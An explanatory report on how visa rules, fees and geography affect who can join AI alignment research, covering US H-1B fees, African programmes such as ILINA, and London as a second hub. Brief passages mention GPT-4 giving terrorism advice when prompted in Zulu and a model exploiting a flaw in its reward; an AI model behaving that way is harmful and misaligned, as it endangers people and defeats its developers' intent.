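The H-1B quota is 65,000 visas a year, with another 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Employers enter a lottery in March for jobs that start in October at the earliest. Universities, their affiliated nonprofits and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the quota and can apply at any time. CHAI is part of the University of California, so it can sponsor a foreign researcher without entering the lottery.

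An independent nonprofit gets the same treatment only if research is a fundamental part of what it does. An institute with a full-time research staff might qualify, but an organisation that mainly runs an office, makes grants or trains newcomers might not. Small nonprofits also have more trouble with the J-1, because they may have to go through an outside sponsor, while large universities run their own approved programmes.

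A rule published on 29 December 2025 improves well-paid workers' odds in the H-1B lottery and lowers those of entry-level workers, according to Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025). Someone in the highest of four wage bands gets four entries, while someone in the lowest gets one. AI companies generally pay more than nonprofits, so the rule gives the companies a further advantage in hiring from abroad.

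### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed the proclamation that created the first fee. It required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition from 21 September, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). In practice, the fee applied to workers who needed a visa from a consulate abroad, since people already in the country could extend or change their status without it. Universities and nonprofit research organisations also had to pay, as Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains. CHAI would have owed $100,000 to hire the professor in Lille, but nothing extra to hire a foreign student finishing a doctorate in Berkeley.

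Judges disagreed about whether the president had the power to impose the fee. American law lets presidents restrict the entry of foreigners whose arrival they consider harmful to the country, and one federal judge held that this authority was broad enough to cover the fee. An association of research universities and the US Chamber of Commerce quickly appealed, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). On 8 June 2026 another judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had sued in Massachusetts. He found that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can authorise (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026).

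Sorokin paused his order four days later so that the government could ask an appeals court for a longer suspension (CUPA-HR, *District Court Stays Order to Vacate H-1B Proclamation Fee*, 2026). On 24 July three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused because they thought the government had failed to show that it was likely to win (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Their refusal freed employers across the country from the fee, but it did not settle whether Sorokin was right. The appeal was still pending in August, as were other cases in California and Washington, according to the immigration law firm Klasko.

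On 18 September, Trump then extended the restrictions for another year, as Reuters' *Trump extends restrictions on H-1B non-immigrant visa program by another year* (2026) reports. The extension does not override the court, and as of early December no later ruling appears to have restored the fee. If the government wins its appeal, it could start collecting the fee again, so an employer who makes an offer now for next autumn cannot be sure what the visa will cost.

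### The proposed replacement

The administration has also tried a different legal basis, the Department of Homeland Security's power to recover the costs of running the immigration system. On 25 August the department's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the quota, on top of existing fees. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the money would replace funds Congress had provided for asylum work. Employers could still argue that charging them to pay for asylum cases is a tax.

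The fee would raise an estimated $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). That equals the fees from 85,000 petitions, the whole annual quota, so the estimate seems to assume that employers would still fill the quota at that price.

The two fees affect different people:

| Hire | Fee of September 2025, now void | Proposed fee of $103,265 |
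|---|---|---|
| A university hires a professor living in France | $100,000 | Nothing |
| A nonprofit research organisation hires the same professor | $100,000 | Nothing, if it is exempt from the quota |
| An AI company hires the same professor | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| An AI company hires a foreign graduate already in the United States | Nothing | $103,265 |
| An employer renews a current worker's H-1B | Nothing | Nothing |

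The proposal would be clearly better than the first fee for an academic abroad who wants to join a university or a research institute, but worse for foreign students at American universities who hope to join a company. If the government revived the first fee and also adopted the proposed one, a company would owe $203,265 to bring the professor from France.

The public had 30 days to comment. BAL's *DHS to propose $103,265 fee for cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026) explains that the fee can take effect only after the department publishes a final rule. The department does not appear to have published one by early December.

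### A charge on recent graduates

In October the department also proposed charging universities whose foreign graduates stay to work through OPT. A university would pay $70,000 the first time it recommended a student and $30,000 for a later recommendation. Most science graduates who used all three years would cost their university $100,000. If one of them then joined an AI company on an H-1B, the company would owe the proposed $103,265. Comments on the OPT charge closed on 9 November, and it too needs a final rule before anyone has to pay.

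O'Brien, an opponent of the fees who works for a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, expects fees this large to "essentially destroy the OPT program". The forecast is plausible because universities gain little financially when former students take jobs elsewhere, so few would want to spend $100,000 to help one do so. More college-educated professionals enter the American workforce through OPT each year than through any other work visa programme.

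O'Brien also cites a review of recent American winners of major scientific and technical awards. It found that 47% were foreign-born and that two-thirds of those, or about 31% of all the winners, had first come to the US as students. The charge would not directly affect professors who trained abroad, but over time it could leave Bay Area organisations with fewer foreign researchers who already know the people there, and make them more dependent on recruiting from other countries.

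### Where nationality matters

The fees are the same for every nationality, but other visa rules differ. Trump barred or restricted visas for citizens of 19 countries in June 2025 and greatly lengthened the list that December. From 1 January 2026, the restrictions covered new visitor, student and J-1 visas for most Nigerians, as well as green cards. They did not suspend H-1B or O-1 visas. A Nigerian professor might therefore have been able to take a permanent job in Berkeley but not to visit for three months beforehand to decide whether to move.

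A French professor doesn't face this problem. She can also attend a short conference in the United States without a visa if she has an electronic travel authorisation. Academics and prospective employers often get to know each other through visits, so people who cannot visit are at a disadvantage when applying for the jobs still legally open to them.

People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the year's supply of green cards, although unused places can sometimes go to those still waiting. Demand from India is so high that many skilled workers born there wait more than ten years. An Indian-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen generally still joins the Indian queue. Workers can often extend an H-1B during the wait, but they still need an employer, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants to leave a company and do independent alignment research.

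### Anthropic's warning to investors

Companies also worry about the foreign staff they already have. In the filing for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, connects the warning to the company's dispute with the administration. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop restrictions on military uses.

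Companies list many remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that the government has planned anything. But officials can single out employers. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that is a key step towards many employment-based green cards. The administration has also proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers who lose their jobs can stay in the country. Without that period, a researcher whose institute ran out of money would be much less likely to find another sponsor.

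Cost is a smaller concern for a company of Anthropic's size. It had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. At $103,265 each, the fees for all of them would have totalled $22.6 million, or about six hours of its revenue in the first half of 2026. One fee would use up the stipends of five MATS fellows. A small company, or a nonprofit that does not qualify as a research organisation, might reasonably hire someone who already has the right to work in the US instead.

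### What AI researchers thought in 2019

AI researchers were complaining about American visas well before these changes. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 replied. Among those living in the United States, 69% said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research there. The figure was 44% in the United Kingdom and 29% in Canada.

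Only 54 respondents lived in the United Kingdom and 22 in Canada, so the margins of error are roughly 13 and 19 percentage points. The United States clearly had the worst reputation of the three, but the samples are too small to rank the other two reliably. Respondents also answered about the country where they already lived, so the survey missed anyone whom that country had kept out.

The United States remained attractive despite visa trouble. Of the respondents who lived elsewhere, 58% saw more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35% for the United Kingdom. When asked what mattered in choosing a country, 91% named professional opportunities, 60% personal relationships and 47% ease of immigration. Better visa rules would therefore help many researchers, but some would still need to find work for a partner or stay close to a parent.

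These answers are seven years old, so they predate the fees, the recent entry bans and the end of free movement between Britain and the European Union. In 2019 the professor in Lille could have taken a job in London without a visa. Today she would need one, so the old British figure is little help in judging how someone like her would fare.

### NeurIPS in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris

Organisations can give people a choice of countries even if they cannot change visa rules. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, added a site in Mexico City to its main meeting in San Diego, partly because attendance was rising and partly because some participants had difficulty getting US visas. It also endorsed EurIPS, a separately organised meeting in Copenhagen.

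In December 2026 the conference is meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, the first time it has used three sites. The stated aim is to give participants around the world fair access. Paris is about an hour by train from Lille, so the professor there could attend for a day without missing a week's teaching.

Places are limited, however. According to NeurIPS (2026), each accepted paper in the main tracks guarantees one place, for the author its team has chosen to present it. Authors can state which city they prefer, but if a site fills up, NeurIPS allots its slots at random, with some weight for need and preference. The guaranteed place is valid only in the city assigned to the paper, and nobody can change the city or the presenter afterwards. An author who needs to avoid the United States could still be assigned to Atlanta, unless the organisers treat the visa problem as a need and have room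 elsewhere.

Other participants register on a first-come, first-served basis. Registration for Sydney and Atlanta opened at 11 p.m. Sydney time, which was 3 p.m. in Paris and 6 a.m. in San Francisco, a reasonable hour for most of the world. Each city has its own waiting list, and the order is partly random, which reduces the advantage of people who can be at a computer the moment registration opens.

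Newcomers to alignment are more likely to be in this general queue because they have not yet had a paper in the field accepted. The workshops, which are smaller meetings on particular subjects, reserve one place for each accepted contribution. A professor could therefore get a place with early work, without first producing a full conference paper.

In August NeurIPS (2026) announced 102 workshops, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. The acceptance rates imply about 220 proposals for Sydney and 110 each for Paris and Atlanta. Paris's lead over Atlanta is therefore too small to show that researchers preferred Europe, and NeurIPS says the available rooms affected the numbers. But nearly all organisers got their first choice of city, so many evidently wanted to meet outside the United States.

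The drawback is that the conference no longer brings everyone together. Sydney has workshops on the scientific foundations of interpretability (the study of the computations inside AI models) and on the safety and security of AI agents, while Paris has one on the security of language models. Sydney's workshops run on 11 and 12 December and those in the other cities on 12 and 13 December, so attending in two cities is impractical.

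If participants were divided among the cities in the same proportions as the workshops, two people choosing independently would be in the same city only about 36% of the time. Colleagues who already know each other can agree on a city in advance, but the professor in Lille is looking for people she doesn't yet know, so she would lose more from the split. Paris is still much better for her than a meeting she cannot attend.

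### What a week can replace

The studies of short meetings suggest that a few days together can be enough to start a collaboration. At NeurIPS the professor could learn which problems people consider promising, hear about an experiment that failed and find someone willing to read her drafts. For someone who wants to work on alignment from her own university, that may be much of what she would otherwise go to Berkeley for.

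A conference is less useful for someone who wants a job in the field, because employers there rely on people who have worked with the candidate, and nobody can supervise a research project in a few days. A visitor may leave with ten new contacts, but none of them will have seen how she handles a difficult result. A conference also cannot give her access to a company's unreleased models or regular lunches with the people in a shared office.

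Meeting once a year may also not be often enough in a field that changes this quickly. Two or three shorter visits, timed for when a project needs discussion, could be more useful than one crowded week. They would need their own funding, and a researcher who cannot enter the United States would have to meet people somewhere else.

### Who is responsible

A US visa refusal shuts someone out of an alignment programme only if they can't take part from outside the country. Someone refused a visa can probably still join MATS in London, subject to British rules, but not Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, which has no remote option. A Berkeley nonprofit can't be blamed for obeying immigration law, but it does decide whether its programme offers places elsewhere.

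A group of ten people cannot open an office in every country, and export rules may bar some foreign researchers from sensitive work wherever they are. Moving everything out of California would only change who is excluded, whereas adding a second site takes nothing away from people who can reach the first.

Large companies have the most options. A company can hire a foreign researcher at its London office and, after a year, apply to transfer them to San Francisco on an L-1, a visa for moves within a company. The L-1 has no annual quota, and neither H-1B fee applies to it. An independent institute without a foreign office can't use this route, but it could ask a university abroad to host the researcher and pay part of the salary.

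MIRI could not have foreseen these fees when it moved to the Bay Area in 2005, but an organisation designing a fellowship in 2026 knows that an admitted applicant may fail to get a visa, and that a court or a proclamation could change the rules between the offer and the start date. It could say in the call for applications whether anyone who cannot get a visa may work remotely, go to another site or keep the place for a later year. This would take little effort, and a professor would know before arranging her leave whether a visa refusal would mean losing the fellowship.

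## The ILINA Program and researchers in the Global South

Africans and South Asians face some of the strictest visa rules, so several groups now train people in AI safety closer to where they live. One of the longest-running, the ILINA Program in Kenya, has offered a seminar and a research fellowship to young Africans since about 2022, and its fellows can take part without a visa. But ILINA works mainly on AI governance (laws, policies and institutions) and recruits people early in their careers, so it does little directly for a Kenyan lecturer who wants to work on alignment.

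### A fellowship run from Nairobi

Cecil Abungu founded and coordinates ILINA. According to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, he has law degrees from Strathmore in Nairobi and from Harvard, lectures at Strathmore and is doing a doctorate at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $294,000 to support his work on a fellowship for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. The fellowship was to focus on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

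The ILINA Program has since moved towards AI. Its 2024 call for applications also invited projects on animal welfare and pandemics, and offered each fellow $3,500. People in Nairobi could attend the seminar in person, while others joined online. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing for the 2026 round, describes a remote programme with occasional meetups and with governance and technical tracks. Fellows attend weekly seminars from April to June, then spend at least 20 hours a week on a project from August to November. Each fellow has a mentor and receives $5,000.

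Excluding seminars, the $5,000 stipend for four months at 20 hours a week comes to about $14 an hour, compared with $40 at MATS. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the programme asked for money to raise the stipend to $12,000 and send fellows to conferences. The higher stipend would come to about $34 an hour for the same hours.

ILINA's larger gifts come from abroad. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $369,000 for ILINA, about 1% of that round's total, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund also recommended $289,000 for MATS, enough to pay the stipends of only 15 fellows, so MATS must raise most of its money elsewhere.

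Personal trust helped ILINA too. One person on Manifund backed the appeal because they knew Abungu's work and trusted him to do more good than harm. Employers in alignment hire in much the same way, and Abungu was better placed to benefit than most people in Nairobi because he had spent years at Harvard and Cambridge.

### What the fellows work on

The programme's most substantial recent publication, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026), argues that companies test their most capable models under Western conditions and may miss ways those models could cause disasters in Africa. It proposes methods for finding these dangers where local data, money and internet access are scarce. Five of its nine authors work at ILINA.

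Other ILINA researchers have written about African access to AI models and why poorer countries should care about highly capable AI. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites work on subjects such as African AI policy, the influence of European law, whistleblower protection and legal responsibility for AI agents. Living in Nairobi makes it easier to interview Kenyan officials, but it doesn't help with studying the computations inside a model, which is closer to what most people in Berkeley mean by alignment.

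### Visas, fares and time zones

American consulates refused 54% of African applicants for study visas in 2022 and 9% of European ones, according to research cited in Devex's *How visa laws hamper development work and what to do about it*. To get ten people into the country at those rates, a programme would have to offer places to about 22 Africans or 11 Europeans. Fellows usually need a J-1 rather than a student visa, and an invitation from a well-known institute may help, so the gap in refusal rates could be smaller for them.

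Some applicants also wait a long time for a visa interview. In April 2024 the next free appointment was about six months away at the US consulate in New Delhi, ten months away in Cotonou, Benin, and almost two years away in Bogotá, according to *Citizenship privilege harms science* (2024), an article in *Nature*. A wait that long after an offer from MATS would prevent even someone certain to get a visa from taking part in Berkeley.

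Europe is often no easier to enter. TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025) reports that Africans paid about €60 million in 2024 for Schengen visa applications that were refused. At €80 to €90 each, that is roughly 700,000 refusals. Only one of 25 people came to a London School of Economics workshop in April 2019, because the Africans invited had not received visas (LSE's *The UK's self-harming scandal of visa rejections for visiting academics*). This was a single event some years ago, but it suggests that London may not be a reliable alternative for people who can't get into the United States.

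Those who get a visa still have to pay for the trip. Suppose a lecturer in Nairobi earns $1,200 a month and wants to attend a conference in San Francisco. A $1,400 return flight, five nights at $180 and a $185 visa fee come to $2,485, or about two months' pay. A Berkeley colleague on $8,000 a month would earn that in under ten days. These salaries and prices are assumptions. If a grant covered the trip only after the visa arrived, the lecturer would still have to pay the visa fee upfront and would lose it if the visa were refused.

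Online meetings avoid both problems, at awkward hours. These are the local times in winter:

| Meeting | Lagos | Nairobi | Dhaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. in Berkeley | 6 p.m. | 8 p.m. | 11 p.m. |
| 5 p.m. in Berkeley | 2 a.m. | 4 a.m. | 7 a.m. |
| 2 p.m. in London | 3 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 8 p.m. |

Researchers in Lagos and Nairobi share most of the working day with London, so a mentor there would suit them much better than one in the Bay Area. Someone in Dhaka could join a late-afternoon discussion in Berkeley before breakfast.

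### Computers, models and references

Ireri and colleagues estimate that using a leading company's model for a research project costs up to $6,000 a month. But their example of 50 million tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure use) at $10 per million comes to $500. If the project used that many tokens every month, it would cost $6,000 a year. Even $500 is more than 40% of the assumed Nairobi salary.

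Free models avoid these bills but require hardware, which Ireri and colleagues estimate costs $4,500 to $9,000 for a medium-sized model and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for the largest. They recommend testing with small models first and sending only the difficult cases to expensive ones. Theorists need much less computing, so this obstacle matters most to people who run experiments.

Companies can also withdraw access. Grace Chege, a researcher at ILINA, warned in a February 2025 webinar that African safety researchers depend on foreign companies' decisions about what to release and to whom. She expected governments to withhold more on national security grounds (Brookings, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*). The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was the kind of restriction she expected.

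An applicant in Dhaka may never have worked with anyone an employer in Berkeley knows. A local programme can help because its fellows finish with a mentor who has seen their research and can recommend them. That may be worth more to them than the $5,000, particularly if the mentor is known abroad.

### Who should define the danger

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, held the webinar as part of a project on AI safety and the "global majority", its term for people in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and Oceania. Okolo (2025) introduced the project in *A new writing series*, arguing that Western institutions have defined safety around their own concerns. She reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. If so, people in Africa have very little say in the research behind systems they increasingly use.

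People who live in small economies have more reason to notice which disasters a high damage threshold leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic count economic damage as catastrophic when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Kenya's economy produces roughly $130 billion a year, so an AI failure could ruin the country without reaching that level. Ireri and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, about $6.5 billion for Kenya. Such a disaster might still qualify under other criteria, since the companies' definitions also cover thousands of deaths and California's law on advanced models uses a figure of $1 billion.

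African governments also want to be present when others share information about risks. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) calls for a regional task force and objects to Africa's exclusion from discussions at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya was, however, a founding member of that network, though one country can hardly represent the continent.

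The speakers at the Brookings webinar disagreed about what safety should mean. Chege's definition centred on preventing harm from the most advanced systems. Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, wanted it to include cultural sensitivity and economic effects. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a student in Australia who spoke about the Pacific, criticised the field for worrying about future machines while data centres consume scarce water and electricity. Letting more people define safety could therefore move money away from alignment. That may be fair to the people affected, but someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger would consider it a drawback.

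This argument is strongest for decisions that affect a whole population, such as which harms are unacceptable and who must pay for them. It does not imply that people from every continent need to check a proof about AI systems.

### Failures that outsiders miss

Local knowledge can also improve the research, because developers who test only in English would miss failures that appear in other languages. Wiaterek and colleagues note that language models produce more false claims in African languages than in English, and that GPT-4 produced advice on terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.

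Researchers don't always have to be local to find such a failure. A team at Brown University in Rhode Island reported the weakness in Zulu in 2023, after machine-translating English requests. Other failures are harder to find from a distance. People often mix two languages in one sentence, and a clinic may lose its connection halfway through a consultation. A tester who has never seen these situations might not think to include them.

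At the webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that tests of whether AI helps criminals would be more realistic if their designers knew how scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia operate. He said these centres have hundreds of thousands of workers and cost Americans alone billions of dollars a year.

Translation can be a problem for researchers as well as models. In *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, a translator describes making a school poster in northern Nigeria and finding no good Hausa words for some of the field's ideas, while the nearest phrases often didn't convey the meaning. This lack of words matters for teaching and public debate, but much less for technical research, which scientists in Nigeria can read and write in English.

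### The same mathematics in Lagos and London

Ireri and colleagues themselves make the best case against a separate African approach to alignment. They divide model training into three parts and ask whether any works differently in Africa. The methods for adjusting a model are the same everywhere, so a model that exploits a flaw in its reward will do so as readily in Lagos as in London. African developers also use the same basic model designs as everyone else. African data do differ, but Ireri and colleagues regard the data as part of a wider range of human behaviour, and any failure the data cause as an ordinary failure to generalise.

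They conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose universal faults than to create new ones. A model may behave well on data like its training data and badly in a language that was rare in that data. A test in Hausa or Zulu might reveal the existing fault before a more serious failure occurred elsewhere. That gives companies a reason to test models in more places, but they could pay local testers to do this without bringing anyone into alignment research.

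The argument also supports including people from the Global South. If alignment is the same problem everywhere, a mathematician in Lagos can contribute as much to it as an equally good one in Berkeley, and the field loses just as much by keeping her out. She should not have to offer a distinctively African insight to justify a place when researchers in California face no similar requirement.

### Scarce mentors and a fellowship in Cape Town

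A harder objection is that experienced alignment researchers have little time to teach. If a mentor can take only one more fellow, choosing someone who will work among other researchers rather than alone at home might lead to more research. The studies of remote teams partly support this, especially for junior researchers.

Kraprayoon similarly questioned whether every country should spend heavily on its own computing infrastructure for AI, which might be out of date by the time it was ready. Ramlal replied that governments would not want to send sensitive data abroad for processing, and Kereopa-Yorke said that the countries that dominate AI may not be dependable partners. Kraprayoon suggested shared access and regional organisations as a compromise. He also thought that a country should not need an advanced laboratory to join the international discussion.

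One way to address the shortage of mentors is to bring fellows together even if their mentors are elsewhere. AI Safety South Africa did this when it ran the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, where fellows studied how AI systems can work with each other and with people. Their mentors came from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and other institutions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

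| | ILINA, 2026 | Cape Town fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Remote, with occasional meetups | In Cape Town |
| Length | Three months of seminars, then four months of part-time research | Three months |
| Money | $5,000 paid to each fellow | About $20,500 to fund each place |
| Intended for | Early-career African researchers | Africans, and people elsewhere who face strict visa rules |

The figure for Cape Town comes from Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal made when the organisers had money for six of the ten fellows they eventually took. A place in Cape Town costs little more than the MATS stipend alone. ILINA could fund four scholarships with the same amount, but its fellows spend far less time together.

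The Cape Town fellows could get to know one another over lunch while still learning from people at leading institutions. Their mentors would probably not hear about a promising idea in the corridor, as they might in Berkeley. Nobody seems to have compared what similar fellows achieve under the two arrangements, so the objection about scarce mentoring remains plausible but untested. That objection is about beginners, and an established professor in Nairobi would probably need much less of a mentor's time.

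### Who stays and who leaves

Local programmes can prepare people for jobs abroad instead of building up research at home. In 2024 ILINA said its alumni had gone on to the fellowship at GovAI, a governance institute then in Oxford, and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa, among other places. In its Manifund appeal, it cited its record of getting people into leading fellowships and organisations as a reason to donate. It does not appear to publish how many alumni have left Africa or returned.

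The individual cases are mixed. Abungu is studying in Cambridge while running a programme for Africans. Elvis Cosmos, a 2023 fellow, teaches space law in Nairobi, according to ASLI's *The Crew*, so he stayed in Kenya but works outside AI. Four of the five ILINA researchers on the 2026 paper list a second African affiliation, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, though some may work for it remotely.

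The Cape Town hub has a better chance of lasting than a programme that depends on one coordinator, because it belongs to a university. According to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*, it plans to teach an honours course in AI safety and expand computing for African researchers. Jonathan Shock, from the university's mathematics department, is another author of the paper, so established academics can join this work without leaving home. But the British and Canadian governments fund the hub, and it would need other support if they stopped.

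Some programmes prepare people to go abroad. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* announced in-person placements of three to six months at organisations such as CHAI in Berkeley and the UK AI Security Institute. Fellows whose visas were delayed could work from shared offices elsewhere. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* describes a group that connects its members with MATS and other foreign programmes, but also wants to start a network of African hubs.

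These aims can conflict when a group is small. If four trained people join each year and a quarter of the members leave, the group will never grow beyond about 16. If only a tenth leave, it can reach 40. With a quarter leaving, it would have to recruit ten people a year to reach 40. Paying for a few permanent posts could therefore help a local centre grow as much as training many more fellows would.

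Departures matter less to the field than to the countries researchers leave. A Kenyan who moves to London may do better alignment research there, and can recommend or supervise people in Nairobi. But if the Kenyan government wants advice on AI, it loses her expertise unless she returns or keeps working on Kenyan questions. If ILINA published the share of its alumni who work in AI safety, as MATS does, and the countries where they live, donors could see which of these results they were paying for.

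## London as a second centre and the proposal for more

Researchers who cannot get into the United States often try England next. London probably has the largest group of AI safety researchers outside the United States, and Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour away by train. Some people find London much easier to reach than Berkeley, but most of them still have to move there.

### How London became a second centre

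Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and it kept its headquarters there after Google bought it in 2014. Academics nearby were studying how advanced technology might cause disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began work in Cambridge in 2012.

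According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute grew out of a Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in 2025.

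A shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), had opened two months before the summit. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* lists Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, among its first occupants. The office also housed training programmes and MATS fellows who were extending their projects. LISA expected many of its users to be visitors from abroad on short stays, or experts living in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. A professor at Oxford could therefore belong to it without giving up a post or moving house.

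London now draws organisations from nearby university towns. GovAI, which began in Oxford, tried out co-working space and networking events at a new London office in 2025, according to its annual report. It also plans to expand in Washington.

### Money, staff and access to models

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2026, the New York Times put the institute's whole workforce at roughly 100. Either figure makes it one of the largest employers in the field, but only some of its staff work on alignment. Others study cyberattacks, biological weapons and the use of AI to influence people.

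On 24 October the government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no period for the spending, but £40 million a year for three years would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is receiving about $10 million this year.

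In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) attribute 12,500 jobs to the organisations that grew up around the institute and the summit. These jobs are spread across a broad industry that checks many kinds of AI system. Very few are probably in alignment, given the estimate of 600 technical AI safety staff worldwide in 2025.

London has fewer of the companies that build the leading models, which limits what its researchers can study. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished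 reviewing them. The institute got its access back after 17 days. A researcher who chooses London to avoid American immigration rules may still depend on decisions made in Washington.

Many alignment projects don't need that access. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the institute, had expected most of the safety research he cared about to fit better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take". Some projects need a company's largest training runs or full access to its newest models, but he now sees much more scope for independent research than he did when he moved.

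### Who finds London easier

Britain's Global Talent visa lets established and promising researchers live in the country without a job offer or a sponsoring employer. An applicant in science usually needs an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society. This could suit an independent researcher with a good record and a grant, who may have no sponsor for an American work visa. It could also help the mathematics professor in Lille, who would need permission to do a half-time MATS fellowship in London. She could apply before MATS made its offers.

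The visa is useful but uncommon. Britain issued 6,655 in 2025 across all the fields it covers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026), and the number has not been rising.

Partners also tend to have an easier time in London. The spouse of someone on a Global Talent or Skilled Worker visa can take almost any job on arrival, while an H-1B holder's spouse often cannot work until the couple is far along in the green card process. London's large job market helps too, though a partner who is a lawyer or nurse may still need months to requalify.

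| Person | What is easier in London | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher born in India | No queue for permanent residence based on country of birth | Up to ten years' wait on lower pay |
| A Nigerian professor invited for three months | The American entry restrictions do not apply | Getting a British visa, and paying for the trip |
| An independent researcher with a grant | A visa that needs no employer | Getting an endorsement |
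| A couple who both need jobs | Both can work from the start | Rent, and sometimes new qualifications |
| A professor at Oxford or Cambridge | Regular visits without moving | Teaching on the days when people meet |
| A professor in Ohio | Nothing | London is farther away than Berkeley |

Under planned changes to British settlement rules, confirmed on 2 November, most Skilled Worker visa holders will wait ten years to settle permanently, as Salmon (2026) explains in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*. The wait falls to five years for those who have earned at least £50,271, more than many postdoctoral researchers make, in three of the previous five years. The changes will also apply to people already in Britain.

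Global Talent visa holders will probably be able to settle after three years, but the government has tied this to a "highest talent group" that it had not defined when it announced the plans. It was waiting for a review that its Migration Advisory Committee published on 17 November.

The government dropped a proposal that could have made a researcher's partner wait much longer to settle. A partner who arrives with the researcher can settle at the same time, while one who comes later must complete the full period separately. If the professor from Lille spent a year in London to see whether the work suited her and her husband then joined her, he could settle a year after she could.

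Other changes should make it easier to get in. From spring 2027, the minimum salary for sponsoring a worker will fall from the median wage in their occupation to the 25th percentile, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. Universities could then sponsor some researchers they can't sponsor now, but at that pay the researchers would usually face the ten-year wait. The government also wants to give the most skilled workers up to six months to find a new job if they lose their sponsor, compared with 60 days in the United States.

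A third change widens a visa for graduates of leading foreign universities to cover the world's top 150. The visa is meant for people with recent degrees, so it would not help a mid-career professor, and few African universities are likely to be on the list.

### What a family would pay

In 2025, a Global Talent visa cost £766 for each family member, plus a yearly National Health Service charge of £1,035 per adult and £776 per child. A couple with two children would have paid £13,930 in advance for three years. The professor from Lille, going alone on a one-year visa, would have paid about £1,800. That is far below the American H-1B fees, but employers pay those, whereas many families have to pay the British charges themselves.

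In June 2026 the British government said it would refund visa fees for high-growth firms that hire from abroad (Koopman, 2026, *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups*). A university or small alignment charity probably wouldn't qualify.

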